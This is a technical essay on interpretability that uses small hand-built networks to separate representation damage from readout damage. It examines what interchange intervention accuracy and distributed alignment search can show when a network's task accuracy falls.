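# Where causal structure resides in neural networks: output readouts and intermediate representations

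## Representations, readouts and the question of location

A neural network computes its answer in stages. The first stage receives numbers describing the input, each stage transforms the numbers it receives, and the last stage produces the answer. Training on examples sets the weights, the constants that the stages multiply by. Interpretability researchers study trained networks to work out which algorithm, if any, the weights carry out. When a network gives a wrong answer, they also want to know where the error arose. An intermediate value may be wrong, which makes the answer wrong even if every later stage works correctly, or a later stage may turn correct intermediate values into the wrong output.

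These two faults can look exactly alike from outside, and a very small network is enough to show it. The task is one that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983: given two pairs of objects, say whether both pairs show the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". Two diamonds followed by two smiling faces call for a yes. So do two unlike shapes followed by two unlike faces. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a hand-built network for this task, and a cut-down version of it handles the case where each object x₁ to x₄ is simply a 0 or a 1:

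h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

k₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

y = k₁ + k₂

The sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first two objects match and 1 if they differ, and the same holds for h₃ + h₄ and the second two. So y is 0 exactly when the two relations agree. The answer is yes if y is 0 and no otherwise.

Now damage it in two ways. In network A, delete the weight that carries x₃ into h₃. The value h₃ is then 0 whatever the input, and the unlike pair (1, 0) leaves the same trace as a matching pair. In network B, leave that weight alone and delete the two weights that carry h₃ into k₁ and k₂. Here is what happens on the input (1, 0, 1, 0), which has two unlike pairs and should get a yes:

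| Network | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | k₁, k₂ | y | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | no |
| B | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | no |

A and B give identical outputs on all sixteen possible inputs, because fixing h₃ at 0 has the same effect on everything after it as ignoring it. Both networks are right on twelve inputs and wrong on the four whose second pair is (1, 0). No test of inputs and outputs alone can distinguish them, even though h₃ still encodes the relevant information in B but not in A.

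### Layers, activations and logits

Each line of that calculation is a layer, and each number in it is the activation of one unit, or neuron. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function (here max(0, ·), called a ReLU) and passes the result to the next layer. A layer's activation vector is the list of its activations. In the table, the first hidden layer of the intact network has the activation vector (1, 0, 1, 0). The corresponding vectors in large language models can have tens of thousands of entries.

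A neural network classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) describes a common set-up in which the last layer, known as the classifier head, is a linear map from the preceding features to the logits, followed by softmax. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so they alone determine the top class. A change to the head can therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one without any change to the earlier layers.

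A language model is a classifier whose classes are all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a way that much later work has adopted. An embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector. A series of blocks then reads from and adds to a running sum, called the residual stream. To predict the next token, the model applies an unembedding matrix W_U to the final vector at the last position in the text, which produces one logit for each token in the vocabulary.

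The simplest transformer has no blocks. It computes W_U W_E, so it can predict the next token only from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". It has one intermediate vector and one matrix that reads it, so the boundary between representation and readout is clear. With a few dozen blocks between W_E and W_U, that boundary is no longer obvious.

### Where to cut

Pick a place in the network. Write h(x) for the vector of activations there when the input is x, and g for everything the network does afterwards. Then the whole network f is

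f(x) = g(h(x)).

The vector h(x) is the representation, and g is the readout. Readout damage is a change to g that leaves h(x) unchanged, and representation damage is a change to h(x). If we cut the toy network after its first hidden layer, h(x) is (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) and g consists of the two remaining lines. Network A then has representation damage and network B has readout damage.

A representation can be damaged without losing any information. Suppose a fault swaps the values of h₂ and h₃. All four numbers are still there, in a known order, but g now adds the wrong ones. On (1, 0, 1, 0) it computes y = 2, so the network wrongly answers no. The network fails because h and g no longer match. By the definitions above, this counts as damage to h, though changing g could equally repair it.

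The equation holds exactly at every layer. *Efficient Stitchable Task Adaptation* (2023) writes a network of L layers as a composition f_L ∘ … ∘ f₁, in which the rightmost function acts first, and allows a split after any layer from 1 to L − 1. It calls the part before the split the "head", although a classifier head is at the end of the network. *KLAS* (2026) writes the same two parts more simply as f≤ᵢ and f>ᵢ.

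The readout g is the part of the network after the cut, so its size depends on where the cut falls. If the cut falls just before the classifier head or the unembedding, g is little more than a table of weights, but an early cut leaves most of the network in g. Model stitching uses this larger kind of readout, attaching the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a simple trained connecting layer. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) counts it as an advantage that the late layers act as a powerful nonlinear decoder for early representations, which a linear classifier cannot do.

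The diagnosis therefore depends on where the cut between representation and readout is placed. If the cut in network B moves one layer later, the representation becomes (k₁, k₂). On the input in the table, this should be (0, 0) but is (1, 0), while the readout y = k₁ + k₂ is correct, so the same two deleted weights now count as representation damage instead of readout damage. At this later cut, A and B also have identical representations on every input, so the difference between them disappears. Every fault is a readout fault if the cut comes before the first layer, and a representation fault if it comes after the last. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim that "the representation survived" unless the layer is specified.

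In a transformer, h(x) has to contain everything that the later layers receive, including the states at other token positions, because attention layers move information between positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes the state at a layer as an array with one column for each token in the text. If an experimenter records only the last column at a middle layer, later layers can still use the other columns, so f(x) = g(h(x)) fails for the recorded vector. A fact missing from that vector may be in the column of an earlier token. The last column is enough to predict the next token only after the final block.

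Researchers can also easily swap in a different readout without noticing. The logit lens, a popular way to inspect transformers, multiplies a middle-layer vector by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens score highest. This pairs an early h with the last piece of g and skips the layers between. Barez and colleagues point out that the method presupposes a vector already in the format that the output layer uses. If the vector is in another format, the lens will give meaningless results even though the model's own later layers can process it correctly. The definitions do not settle how late in a given model the layers start to act as a mere readout, so this has to be determined empirically.

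### When an internal value is wrong

So far, "representation" has meant only a vector. Philosophers and neuroscientists usually require more of a representation, and this disagreement bears on whether network A contains an error at all.

In A, the values of h₃ and h₄ are (0, 0) both when the second pair matches and when it is (1, 0). One could say that this state represents "matching or (1, 0)" and is never mistaken. *Use and usability* (2026) discusses the same argument for an internal state that responds to both faces and electrical outlets. Taken by itself, the state accurately represents the category "face or outlet". It misrepresents only relative to some task, such as identifying other people.

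Geiger and colleagues consider a case much like network A, in which a pair of unlike inputs puts part of a network into the state that normally goes with like inputs, and the network outputs the wrong label. They find it natural to say that this part misrepresents the pair, and that this helps to explain the mistake. But a slightly different algorithm, with the exception written into it, would describe the faulty network perfectly, and on their theory of implementation that is strictly the algorithm the network implements. They prefer the algorithm without the exception because it is simpler and may predict better, or because some larger system treats the deviation as an error and corrects it. So whether h₃ is wrong depends on an algorithm that somebody has proposed, as well as on the network's weights.

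Network B has the opposite problem. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines a vector as representing a signal whenever a chosen method can recover the signal from it, regardless of how the signal got there. By that definition B represents the unlike pair, since anyone can read it from h₃. Geiger and colleagues use stricter criteria: a state must carry the information, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be capable of being wrong. Nothing downstream in B depends on h₃, so h₃ fails the second criterion. Using "representation" to mean only the vector itself avoids settling the matter by definition, and keeps whether a vector contains a fact separate from whether the network uses it, so that each question has its own evidence.

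### Accuracy, probes, causal models and interventions

Task accuracy is the fraction of a network's answers that are correct on ordinary inputs, without interventions. Networks A and B each get 12 of 16 answers right, or 75 per cent.

A probe is a separate classifier that a researcher trains on a frozen network's representations to predict some property of the input. In network B, a probe could predict whether the second pair differs by checking whether h₃ + h₄ exceeds one half. It would be right on all sixteen inputs, although B itself gets four of them wrong. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) accordingly uses separate symbols for the model's performance on its task and the probe's performance on its own. A good probe score shows that the property can be decoded from the vector, but not that the network's later layers use it.

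Asking about use requires a way to write down what depends on what, and a causal model provides one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the others. For example, the obvious algorithm for the pairs task has four input variables, two intermediate variables and an output. The intermediate variables, Same₁ and Same₂, are 1 when their respective pairs match and 0 when they do not, and the output is yes when Same₁ equals Same₂. A neural network is also a causal model in this sense, with neurons as its variables. The claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore a claim about how two causal models correspond, one with a few named variables (the high-level model) and one with very many unnamed ones.

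An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value and lets everything downstream run as usual. On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the algorithm has Same₁ = 0 and Same₂ = 0 and answers yes. Forcing Same₂ to 1 changes the answer to no. The corresponding intervention in the intact network sets h₃ and h₄ to 0, which changes y from 0 to 1 and the answer to no. If interventions on a high-level variable and on its assigned part of the network consistently have the same effect, the two are causally aligned. In practice, researchers usually take the inserted value from a run of the network on another input, which is called an interchange intervention.

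High accuracy cannot replace this kind of evidence. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers and never makes a mistake. Its correct sums do not show whether it first adds two of the numbers and then the third. It is much less clear what to conclude when a network that used to follow an algorithm starts to get answers wrong. Network A suggests that lost accuracy can show lost causal alignment, but network B, where h₃ still holds the right value, suggests that one should not assume it does.

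If accuracy does not show where the loss occurs, another test has to, and it must distinguish A from B even though their outputs never differ. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) argues that no repair can succeed until the type of failure has been identified. How interpretability practice should change remains a question, because its causal methods intervene on h(x) but judge the result by the network's output. Every such measurement therefore passes through g, even when g is the part that is broken.

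## Interchange interventions and what their score measures

An interchange intervention runs a network on one input but replaces some of its internal values with those from a run on another input. Suppose an experimenter thinks that, in the intact network for the pairs task, (h₁, h₂) stands for Same₁ and (h₃, h₄) for Same₂. The experimenter tests the claim about (h₃, h₄) as follows.

1. Run the network on a base input, say (0, 0, 1, 1). Both pairs match, the first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 0), and the answer is yes.
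2. Run it on a source input, say (0, 1, 1, 0). Both pairs differ, the first hidden layer is (0, 1, 1, 0), and the answer is again yes.
3. Run the base input a second time, but overwrite h₃ and h₄ with their values from the source run. The first hidden layer is now (0, 0, 1, 0).
4. Let the later layers run as usual. They compute k₁ = 0, k₂ = 1 and y = 1, so the answer is no.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Same₁ keeps its base value of 1, Same₂ takes its source value of 0, and the algorithm answers no.

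The network's output matches the algorithm's, so this swap counts as a success. Without the swap, the network outputs yes for both inputs, so the no cannot be a repeat of either answer. Many papers call this operation activation patching. Geiger and colleagues propose treating "interchange intervention" and "activation patching" as synonyms, although some researchers also use "activation patching" for other edits, such as setting activations to zero.

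Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps on which the two agree. With N possible inputs and one source per swap, it is

IIA = (1/N²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[ g(h′(b, s)) = A(b, s) ],

where h′(b, s) is the base representation with the chosen part taken from the source, A(b, s) is the algorithm's answer after the matching swap, and 1[·] is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. The toy task has 16 inputs and therefore 256 pairs of base and source. The intact network agrees with the algorithm on all of them.

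Although the intervention changes values inside the network, the formula compares only outputs, and its score cannot distinguish networks A and B from the previous section, one of which lost the value while the other ignores it. In both, a source whose second pair is (1, 0) has the effect of a matching pair and produces the wrong output. This happens for a quarter of the sources, so both networks score 192 out of 256, or 75 per cent. Swapping (h₁, h₂) instead also gives 75 per cent for both.

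### Exact and approximate abstraction

IIA is a graded version of an all-or-nothing relation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it with a translation τ, which turns activations into values of the high-level variables. A high-level model H is a constructive abstraction of a network L if

τ(L_I(x)) = H_τ(I)(τ(x))

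for every input x and every intervention I that τ can translate. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same values as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

The translation covers every high-level variable, including the output. When the intervention I changes nothing, the equation requires the network to give the algorithm's answer on every input. So if the algorithm solves the task, a single wrong answer from the network rules out exact abstraction, however orderly its internals are.

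This excludes both A and B, which fail the definition at different places. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues translate an internal state by finding the inputs that produce it and assigning it the value that the high-level variable has on those inputs. In A, matching pairs and the pair (1, 0) share the state (h₃, h₄) = (0, 0), so this method assigns it both values of Same₂. They note that the abstraction relation does not hold in that case. In B the method works, because (0, 0) occurs only for matching pairs, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) occur only for differing pairs. There the equation fails only at the output.

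Researchers can check the exact relation by brute force only when a network is very small. The hand-built network that the toy simplifies accepts one of three shapes in each position, which gives 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two. Geiger and colleagues supply code that confirms the relation for all these cases.

Trained networks rarely meet this standard, so the theory also has an approximate version. In it, the researcher chooses a function that compares the translated network state with the state of the algorithm, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic that combines the comparisons into one number. For IIA, the comparison is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they do not, and the statistic is the average. Scoring only the output is a convention, since the comparison function in the general definition takes the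 values of all the high-level variables. Averaging is also a convention, and an earlier proposal by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern instead uses the largest discrepancy over all interventions.

### Distributed alignment search

In the toy network each variable has its own neurons. In trained networks a variable is often spread over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to several variables. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs that are 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees:

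h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs.

Suppose h₁ stands for the first input and h₂ for the second. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), replacing the base's first variable with the source's should give "true", because both variables are then 1. But h₁ from the source is 0.60 and h₂ from the base is 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 gives "false". This one pair rules out exact abstraction under that alignment, even though 15 of the 16 pairs come out right, for an IIA of about 94 per cent.

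The fault is in the alignment. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees makes its two coordinates x₁ and x₂. If we then swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the hidden layer becomes (0.60, 1.28). Its coordinates sum to 1.88 and the answer is "true", as the algorithm predicts.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for such a rotation automatically. Its swap is

h′(b, s) = R⁻¹( (I − M) R h(b) + M R h(s) ).

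Here R is the rotation, I is the identity matrix, and M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each rotated coordinate taken from the source and a 0 for each one kept from the base. To train R, the experimenter runs the algorithm on many pairs of base and source and records its answer after each swap as the counterfactual label. The experimenter then makes the corresponding swaps in the network and adjusts R by gradient descent to reduce the cross-entropy between the network's outputs and these labels. The network's weights stay frozen, so training changes only the alignment map.

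Geiger and colleagues tried this on a version of the pairs task in which each object is a random vector. They trained a feed-forward network with three hidden layers until it solved the task perfectly, also on objects that it had not seen in training. Then they searched each layer for the variables of three different algorithms. All three algorithms solve the task, so the network's accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of them. With 16 neurons per layer and the largest subspaces they tried at that width, the best scores were:

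| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

These scores are the best of three training runs and were measured on the data that trained the rotation, so they slightly overstate the fit. The contrast is still large, since the first algorithm fits the first layer perfectly while the third stays near chance everywhere. Without a rotation, the best alignment that a search over groups of neurons found for the first algorithm scored only 0.60.

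IIA falls from 1.00 to 0.50 within a single network that makes no mistakes. The toy network suggests why. Its second hidden layer, (k₁, k₂), is (0, 0) both when both pairs match and when both differ. By then the network has merged the two relations into the answer, so no division of (k₁, k₂) can keep Same₁ from the base and take Same₂ from the source. Something similar presumably happens in the trained network. A network can therefore have a low IIA at one layer despite perfect accuracy and a perfect alignment one or two layers earlier.

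Even a perfect IIA doesn't show how the network stores the variable. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues used BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another. The sentences differed by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that behaved exactly like the variable "the first word entails the second", with an IIA of 1.00. A second rotation then split this subspace into two parts that represented the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. So the subspace appears to store the two words, from which later layers can work out the relation. The same attempt failed on the pairs task, where a search for the first object's identity inside the subspace for "the first pair matches" scored 0.51. In that task, the network had already computed the relation by the first layer, rather than just storing the objects'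 identities.

DAS still requires the experimenter to say in advance how many coordinates each variable gets. For a representation with 1,024 dimensions, a full search would mean 1,024 separate training runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number along with the rotation. It replaces the 0s and 1s in M with a soft mask. For variable j, the entry for coordinate k is

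sigmoid((k − b_j)/β) · sigmoid((b_{j+1} − k)/β),

which is close to 1 between the learned boundaries b_j and b_{j+1} and close to 0 outside them. The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β sets how gradual the rise is. Training lowers β step by step until the edges are sharp, and for the final evaluation the method rounds each entry to 0 or 1. This made the search affordable for Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, where the rotation alone has 16.8 million entries.

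### Two swaps that measure only accuracy

Two special cases of the formula for h′ show how much of an IIA score can come from ordinary task performance.

When the base and the source are the same input, h(s) = h(b), so recombining the rotated pieces gives h(b) for any R and M. The network then outputs g(h(b)) = f(b), its ordinary answer. The algorithm's swap changes nothing either, so it also gives its ordinary answer to b. IIA is then the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree, which is the network's task accuracy if the algorithm solves the task. Geiger and colleagues note this equivalence directly after defining the score.

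Now let the inputs differ, but swap the whole representation, so that M is the identity matrix. The base drops out:

h′(b, s) = R⁻¹ R h(s) = h(s), so g(h′(b, s)) = g(h(s)) = f(s).

The network gives its ordinary answer to the source. In the algorithm, the matching intervention sets every intermediate variable to its source value, so the predicted output is the correct answer to the source. IIA therefore equals task accuracy again, this time over the sources. This result depends only on g receiving all of h, so it holds at any layer, for any rotation, and even for a network that solves the task by an entirely different algorithm.

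In both cases the experiment only compares inputs with outputs. Geiger and colleagues represent this kind of test as a causal model with two variables, an input and the output it causes. Internal structure affects the score only when part of h comes from one input and part from another, because the later layers then have to combine values that did not arise together.

A whole swap can also be the wrong test for a claim. If the claim concerns only Same₂ but the experimenter swaps all of (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) in the intact toy network, the network outputs the source's answer, while the algorithm combines Same₁ from the base with Same₂ from the source. The two agree only when base and source have the same value of Same₁, which happens half the time, so a network that follows the algorithm perfectly would score 50 per cent.

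### An IIA that matches accuracy

The second derivation explains a recent result. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five Pythia language models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) on a copying task, in which the model should produce D after a sequence of the form A B C D … A B C. They took pairs of prompts with different correct answers and, one layer at a time, replaced the residual-stream vector at the last position of one prompt with the vector from the other, the source prompt. IIA was the share of swaps after which the model produced the source prompt's answer.

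At layers 0 to 2 this never happened. At the best layer, it happened in 92 to 98 per cent of cases for the four larger models and about 47 per cent for the smallest. In all five models, this peak was roughly equal to the model's accuracy on the same examples without a swap. The smallest model's ordinary accuracy ranged from 30 per cent on the rarest words in the main test to 67 per cent on the most common.

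After the final block, only the vector at the last position of h affects the next token, so swapping it makes the model return its ordinary answer to the source. This is still nearly true a few layers earlier. With layers numbered from 0, the score peaks at the last layer in three of the models and two layers before it in the other two. The derivation therefore predicts a peak close to task accuracy, which would also appear in a model that copied by some other mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the smallest model's low score to its limited capacity. That explanation fits, since a model that answers about half of the prompts correctly will also get about half of the swaps right.

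The rise across layers is more informative because it shows when information reaches the last position. At layers 0 to 2, the vector at that position does not yet carry what the model needs to output the source's answer. By the peak layer, that information has arrived from earlier positions. The rise does not show which intermediate variables the model used along the way.

The same point weakens one of the paper's arguments on its main question, whether the models process rare and common words by different mechanisms. When Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped vectors between prompts made of rarer and more common words, IIA was within 0.004 of its value for swaps between prompts of the same kind, and they conclude that the representations are causally interchangeable. But swapping the whole vector at the last layer makes the model give its ordinary answer to the source prompt, even if it computes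 that layer's vectors in unrelated ways for the two kinds of prompt. The evidence is slightly better for the two models with earlier peaks, because their remaining layers can still use information from other positions of the base prompt.

A different experiment in the same preprint gives better support for a shared mechanism. For each range of word frequency, the researchers separately extracted the connections in each model that mattered for copying. Connections found for only one range raised accuracy on the other ranges by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own range. This test does not depend on replacing a complete final state.

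### Scores above and below task accuracy

For partial swaps, IIA can differ from task accuracy, but it is usually close to it or lower. Wu and colleagues observe that task accuracy mostly limits IIA, though IIA can occasionally be higher when a swap puts the model in a better state. Both observations follow from the place of g in the formula, because the same later layers produce the ordinary answers and the answers after a swap. If those layers produce a wrong answer from a certain state in ordinary runs, they will also do so when that state comes from a source.

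In Network A, a swap can correct a wrong answer. The network wrongly outputs no on the base (1, 0, 1, 0), but it correctly outputs yes if (h₃, h₄) come from a source whose second pair is (0, 1). An experimenter who used only bases with the second pair (1, 0), and only sources with some other second pair, would find a task accuracy of 0 on the bases and an IIA of 100 per cent. Over all 256 pairs, swaps introduce the bad state produced by (1, 0) as often as they remove it, so the gains and losses cancel and IIA returns to 75 per cent.

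They do not always cancel, because swapping can make a combination more or less common than it is in the test set. Suppose a different fault in the readout makes the toy network fail only when both pairs are (1, 0), and the experimenter swaps (h₃, h₄). On a test set made up of (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), the network gets one of two inputs right, so its task accuracy is 50 per cent. Of the four possible swaps, only the one that uses (1, 0, 1, 0) as both base and source produces the failing combination, so IIA is 75 per cent, which is above task accuracy. On a test set made up of (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), task accuracy is 100 per cent. The swap with (1, 0, 0, 0) as base and (0, 0, 1, 0) as source is the only one of the four that produces the failing combination, so IIA is again 75 per cent, but this is now below task accuracy.

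The constraint also depends on which algorithm the experimenter tests. Wu and colleagues point out that IIA can reach 100 per cent in a network that makes mistakes, provided that the algorithm predicts those mistakes. Networks A and B, for example, agree on every swap with an algorithm that counts the pair (1, 0) as a match. In practice, researchers nearly always test an algorithm that solves the task perfectly, so each of the network's errors is a potential disagreement. Wu and colleagues therefore expect only partial support for such an algorithm in an imperfect network, even with the right hypothesis and an ideal search.

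They also warn that a low score doesn't prove the structure is missing. Researchers may not have thought of the right algorithm, or the network may encode its variables non-linearly, so that no rotation can isolate them. Damage to g could also lower the score, as with network B's 75 per cent.

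## Whether lost accuracy shows lost causal alignment

When a network that used to follow an algorithm starts to make mistakes, it is tempting to conclude that the algorithm's variables have disappeared from it. That conclusion takes five steps:

1. Before the damage, the network implemented a certain algorithm.
2. The algorithm gives the correct output on every input.
3. The network now gives wrong outputs on some inputs.
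4. So the network no longer implements the algorithm.
5. So the algorithm's internal variables are gone from the network.

Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3, with one small proviso. Step 5 does not follow from step 4.

### A wrong output rules out the whole algorithm

Exact abstraction requires the network's output, as well as its internal variables, to match the causal model, so one wrong answer rules it out, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues also note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025).

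Sutter and colleagues' main theorem is that if the alignment map may be any invertible function, then under a few conditions every algorithm is an abstraction of every network. Even with maps this flexible, one of the conditions is that the network solves the task. An invertible map can rearrange a hidden layer in any way, but Sutter and colleagues fix the translation of the output layer, taking the most probable class as the network's answer, so no map can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

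The proviso is that the translation must stay the same before and after the damage. Suppose a fault swaps the two output labels of a network that had solved a yes/no task. Its accuracy drops to zero, but a translation that swaps the labels back restores an exact match with the algorithm. In the general theory of Geiger and colleagues, the researcher chooses how to translate outputs as well as hidden states, so step 4 needs a fixed translation as an extra premise. Most people would accept this premise, since the network's users still read its answers the same way.

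Step 4 becomes much weaker if "implements" means a high IIA instead of an exact match. Take the average over all pairs of N inputs. Only N of the N² pairs use the same input as base and source, and only in those pairs must the network repeat its ordinary answer whatever the alignment map. Accuracy alone therefore guarantees no more than

IIA ≤ 1 − (1 − accuracy)/N.

With 1,000 inputs, a network that gets everything wrong could in principle have an IIA of 99.9 per cent. In practice, Sutter and colleagues used a flexible non-linear alignment map to reach an IIA of 100 per cent in randomly initialised language models, which had learned nothing about the task. So a high IIA in a failing network does not prove that the algorithm survived, at least when the alignment map is this flexible.

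### A network that keeps its variables and loses its accuracy

A network agrees with an algorithm when it matches the algorithm's output and every one of its internal variables. A wrong output rules out full agreement, but the network may still match every internal variable.

For example, a network can be given the task y = (x₁ XOR x₂) AND x₃, where each input is 0 or 1 and XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. All eight input combinations are equally likely. The network computes p = x₁ XOR x₂ and q = x₃ and stores each value at its own site in the representation. Its readout computes p AND q by outputting 1 if p + q is at least 1.5.

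We can damage the network in two ways. The OR network lowers the readout's threshold to 0.5, so either value is enough to switch the output on. The x₁ network keeps the original readout, but its first site carries x₁ instead of p.

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | p | q | Correct answer | OR network | x₁ network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
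| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |

To test for p, an experimenter replaces the value at the first site with the value that site takes on an independently chosen source input. For instance, with base (0, 0, 0) and source (1, 0, 0), the OR network's representation becomes (1, 0) and its output is 1. The algorithm outputs 1 AND 0, which is 0, so this swap counts as a failure. Over all 64 pairs of base and source, the OR network agrees with the algorithm on 32 and the x₁ network agrees with it on 48.

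| Network | Task accuracy | IIA for p | Accuracy after the best refit | IIA after the best refit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OR network | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| x₁ network | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The last two columns give the scores with the best possible readout of the two stored values, which researchers approximate in real networks by refitting the readout. In the OR network, resetting the threshold to 1.5 corrects every error. In the x₁ network, no replacement readout improves the scores. Inputs (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) both produce the stored pair (0, 1), and inputs (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) both produce (1, 1). The two inputs in each group have different correct answers, so any readout must get one of them wrong.

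So p is intact in the OR network and gone from the x₁ network, yet the OR network has both lower accuracy and lower IIA. Using either score to judge whether p survived would rank the two networks the wrong way round. The x₁ network's 75 per cent accuracy isn't evidence of partial competence, because the correct answer is 0 on six of the eight inputs and a network that always outputs 0 would also score 75 per cent.

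IIA equals accuracy in every row because each swap puts the network in the state it would reach on an ordinary input with x₁ and x₂ from the source and x₃ from the base. Each of the eight inputs arises this way from eight of the 64 pairs.

### Three claims about survival

"The network still implements the algorithm" can mean at least three things, and the OR network satisfies two of them.

The most demanding is that the network matches the whole algorithm, output included. Neither damaged network does.

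A weaker claim is that the network matches the algorithm once we change the algorithm's output rule. Geiger and colleagues call such a change a soft intervention, because it replaces the function that computes a variable with another function rather than with a constant. If we replace AND with OR in the algorithm, the OR network matches it on all 64 swaps, which gives an IIA of 100 per cent without any change to the network. For the x₁ network, none of the 16 possible rules for computing a 0 or 1 from p and q brings IIA above 75 per cent, because when x₃ is 1 the network's output depends on x₁, which by itself gives no information about p.

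The weakest claim is that one variable survives, meaning that the value at its site still changes when the variable changes. This can be true even if another part of the representation is broken. Suppose the site for q is stuck at 1, while p and the threshold of 1.5 are correct. The network then outputs p whatever x₃ is. Its accuracy and its IIA for p are both 75 per cent. The x₁ network, which has lost p, has the same scores. Even the best refit on the two stored values leaves accuracy at 75 per cent, because the answer also depends on x₃. A refit on the whole task can therefore fail to reveal that a variable has survived if it is the only one that has.

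The stuck network also shows why IIA is a poor test of the claim about a changed output rule. If the new rule is y = p, the network agrees with the revised algorithm on every swap, including swaps of q, because neither uses q. IIA scores only outputs, so it cannot detect that q is no longer in the representation, a limitation that *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) also criticises. Under the full definition of abstraction, the site for q would have to follow x₃, and the stuck network would fail.

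Under that full definition, if a network matches the algorithm, then it matches it with some output rule, and if it matches it with some output rule, then p survives. Neither implication holds in reverse. Step 5 of the argument is that no internal variable survives, but step 4 shows only that the network no longer matches the whole algorithm.

Trained language models may contain cases like the OR network. The evidence comes from a single preprint, *Wrong Before Right* (2026), which reports that two models were at least 95 per cent accurate on matched pairs of test sentences but did much worse when they had to generate free text about natural scenarios. The drop could mean that the mechanism fades in natural settings, or that only the readout does. When the experimenters took the answer from the models' choice between candidate meanings, accuracy rose from 54 to 85 per cent for Llama-8B, but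 only from 69 to 72 per cent for Qwen-7B. The Llama-8B gain would be expected if the model had kept much of the relevant information and the readout was poor. However, choosing between candidates is probably easier than generating an answer, so some of the gain may not come from recovering that information. The small gain for Qwen-7B gives little support to a poor readout as the explanation for that model's drop.

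### Whether p is still p

A critic can reply that the OR network doesn't contain p. In the algorithm, p switches the output on only together with q, whereas in the OR network a 1 at the first site is enough on its own. If a variable's identity depends on both its causes and its effects, then a site with the right causes but the wrong effects contains a different variable, and step 5 holds after all.

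This objection is serious because Geiger and colleagues, in their account of computational explanation, hold that explaining an outcome means finding what makes a difference to it and answering "what-if-things-were-different" questions. By that standard, the old description of p has become unreliable, since predictions from it about what the OR network does after a swap would be wrong half the time.

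But the objection is hard to reconcile with how causal models work. A soft intervention on y changes only y's function, so p is the same variable before and after. If changing y's function also changed the identity of p, no one could describe an intervention that alters one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged, and causal models exist largely to describe such interventions.

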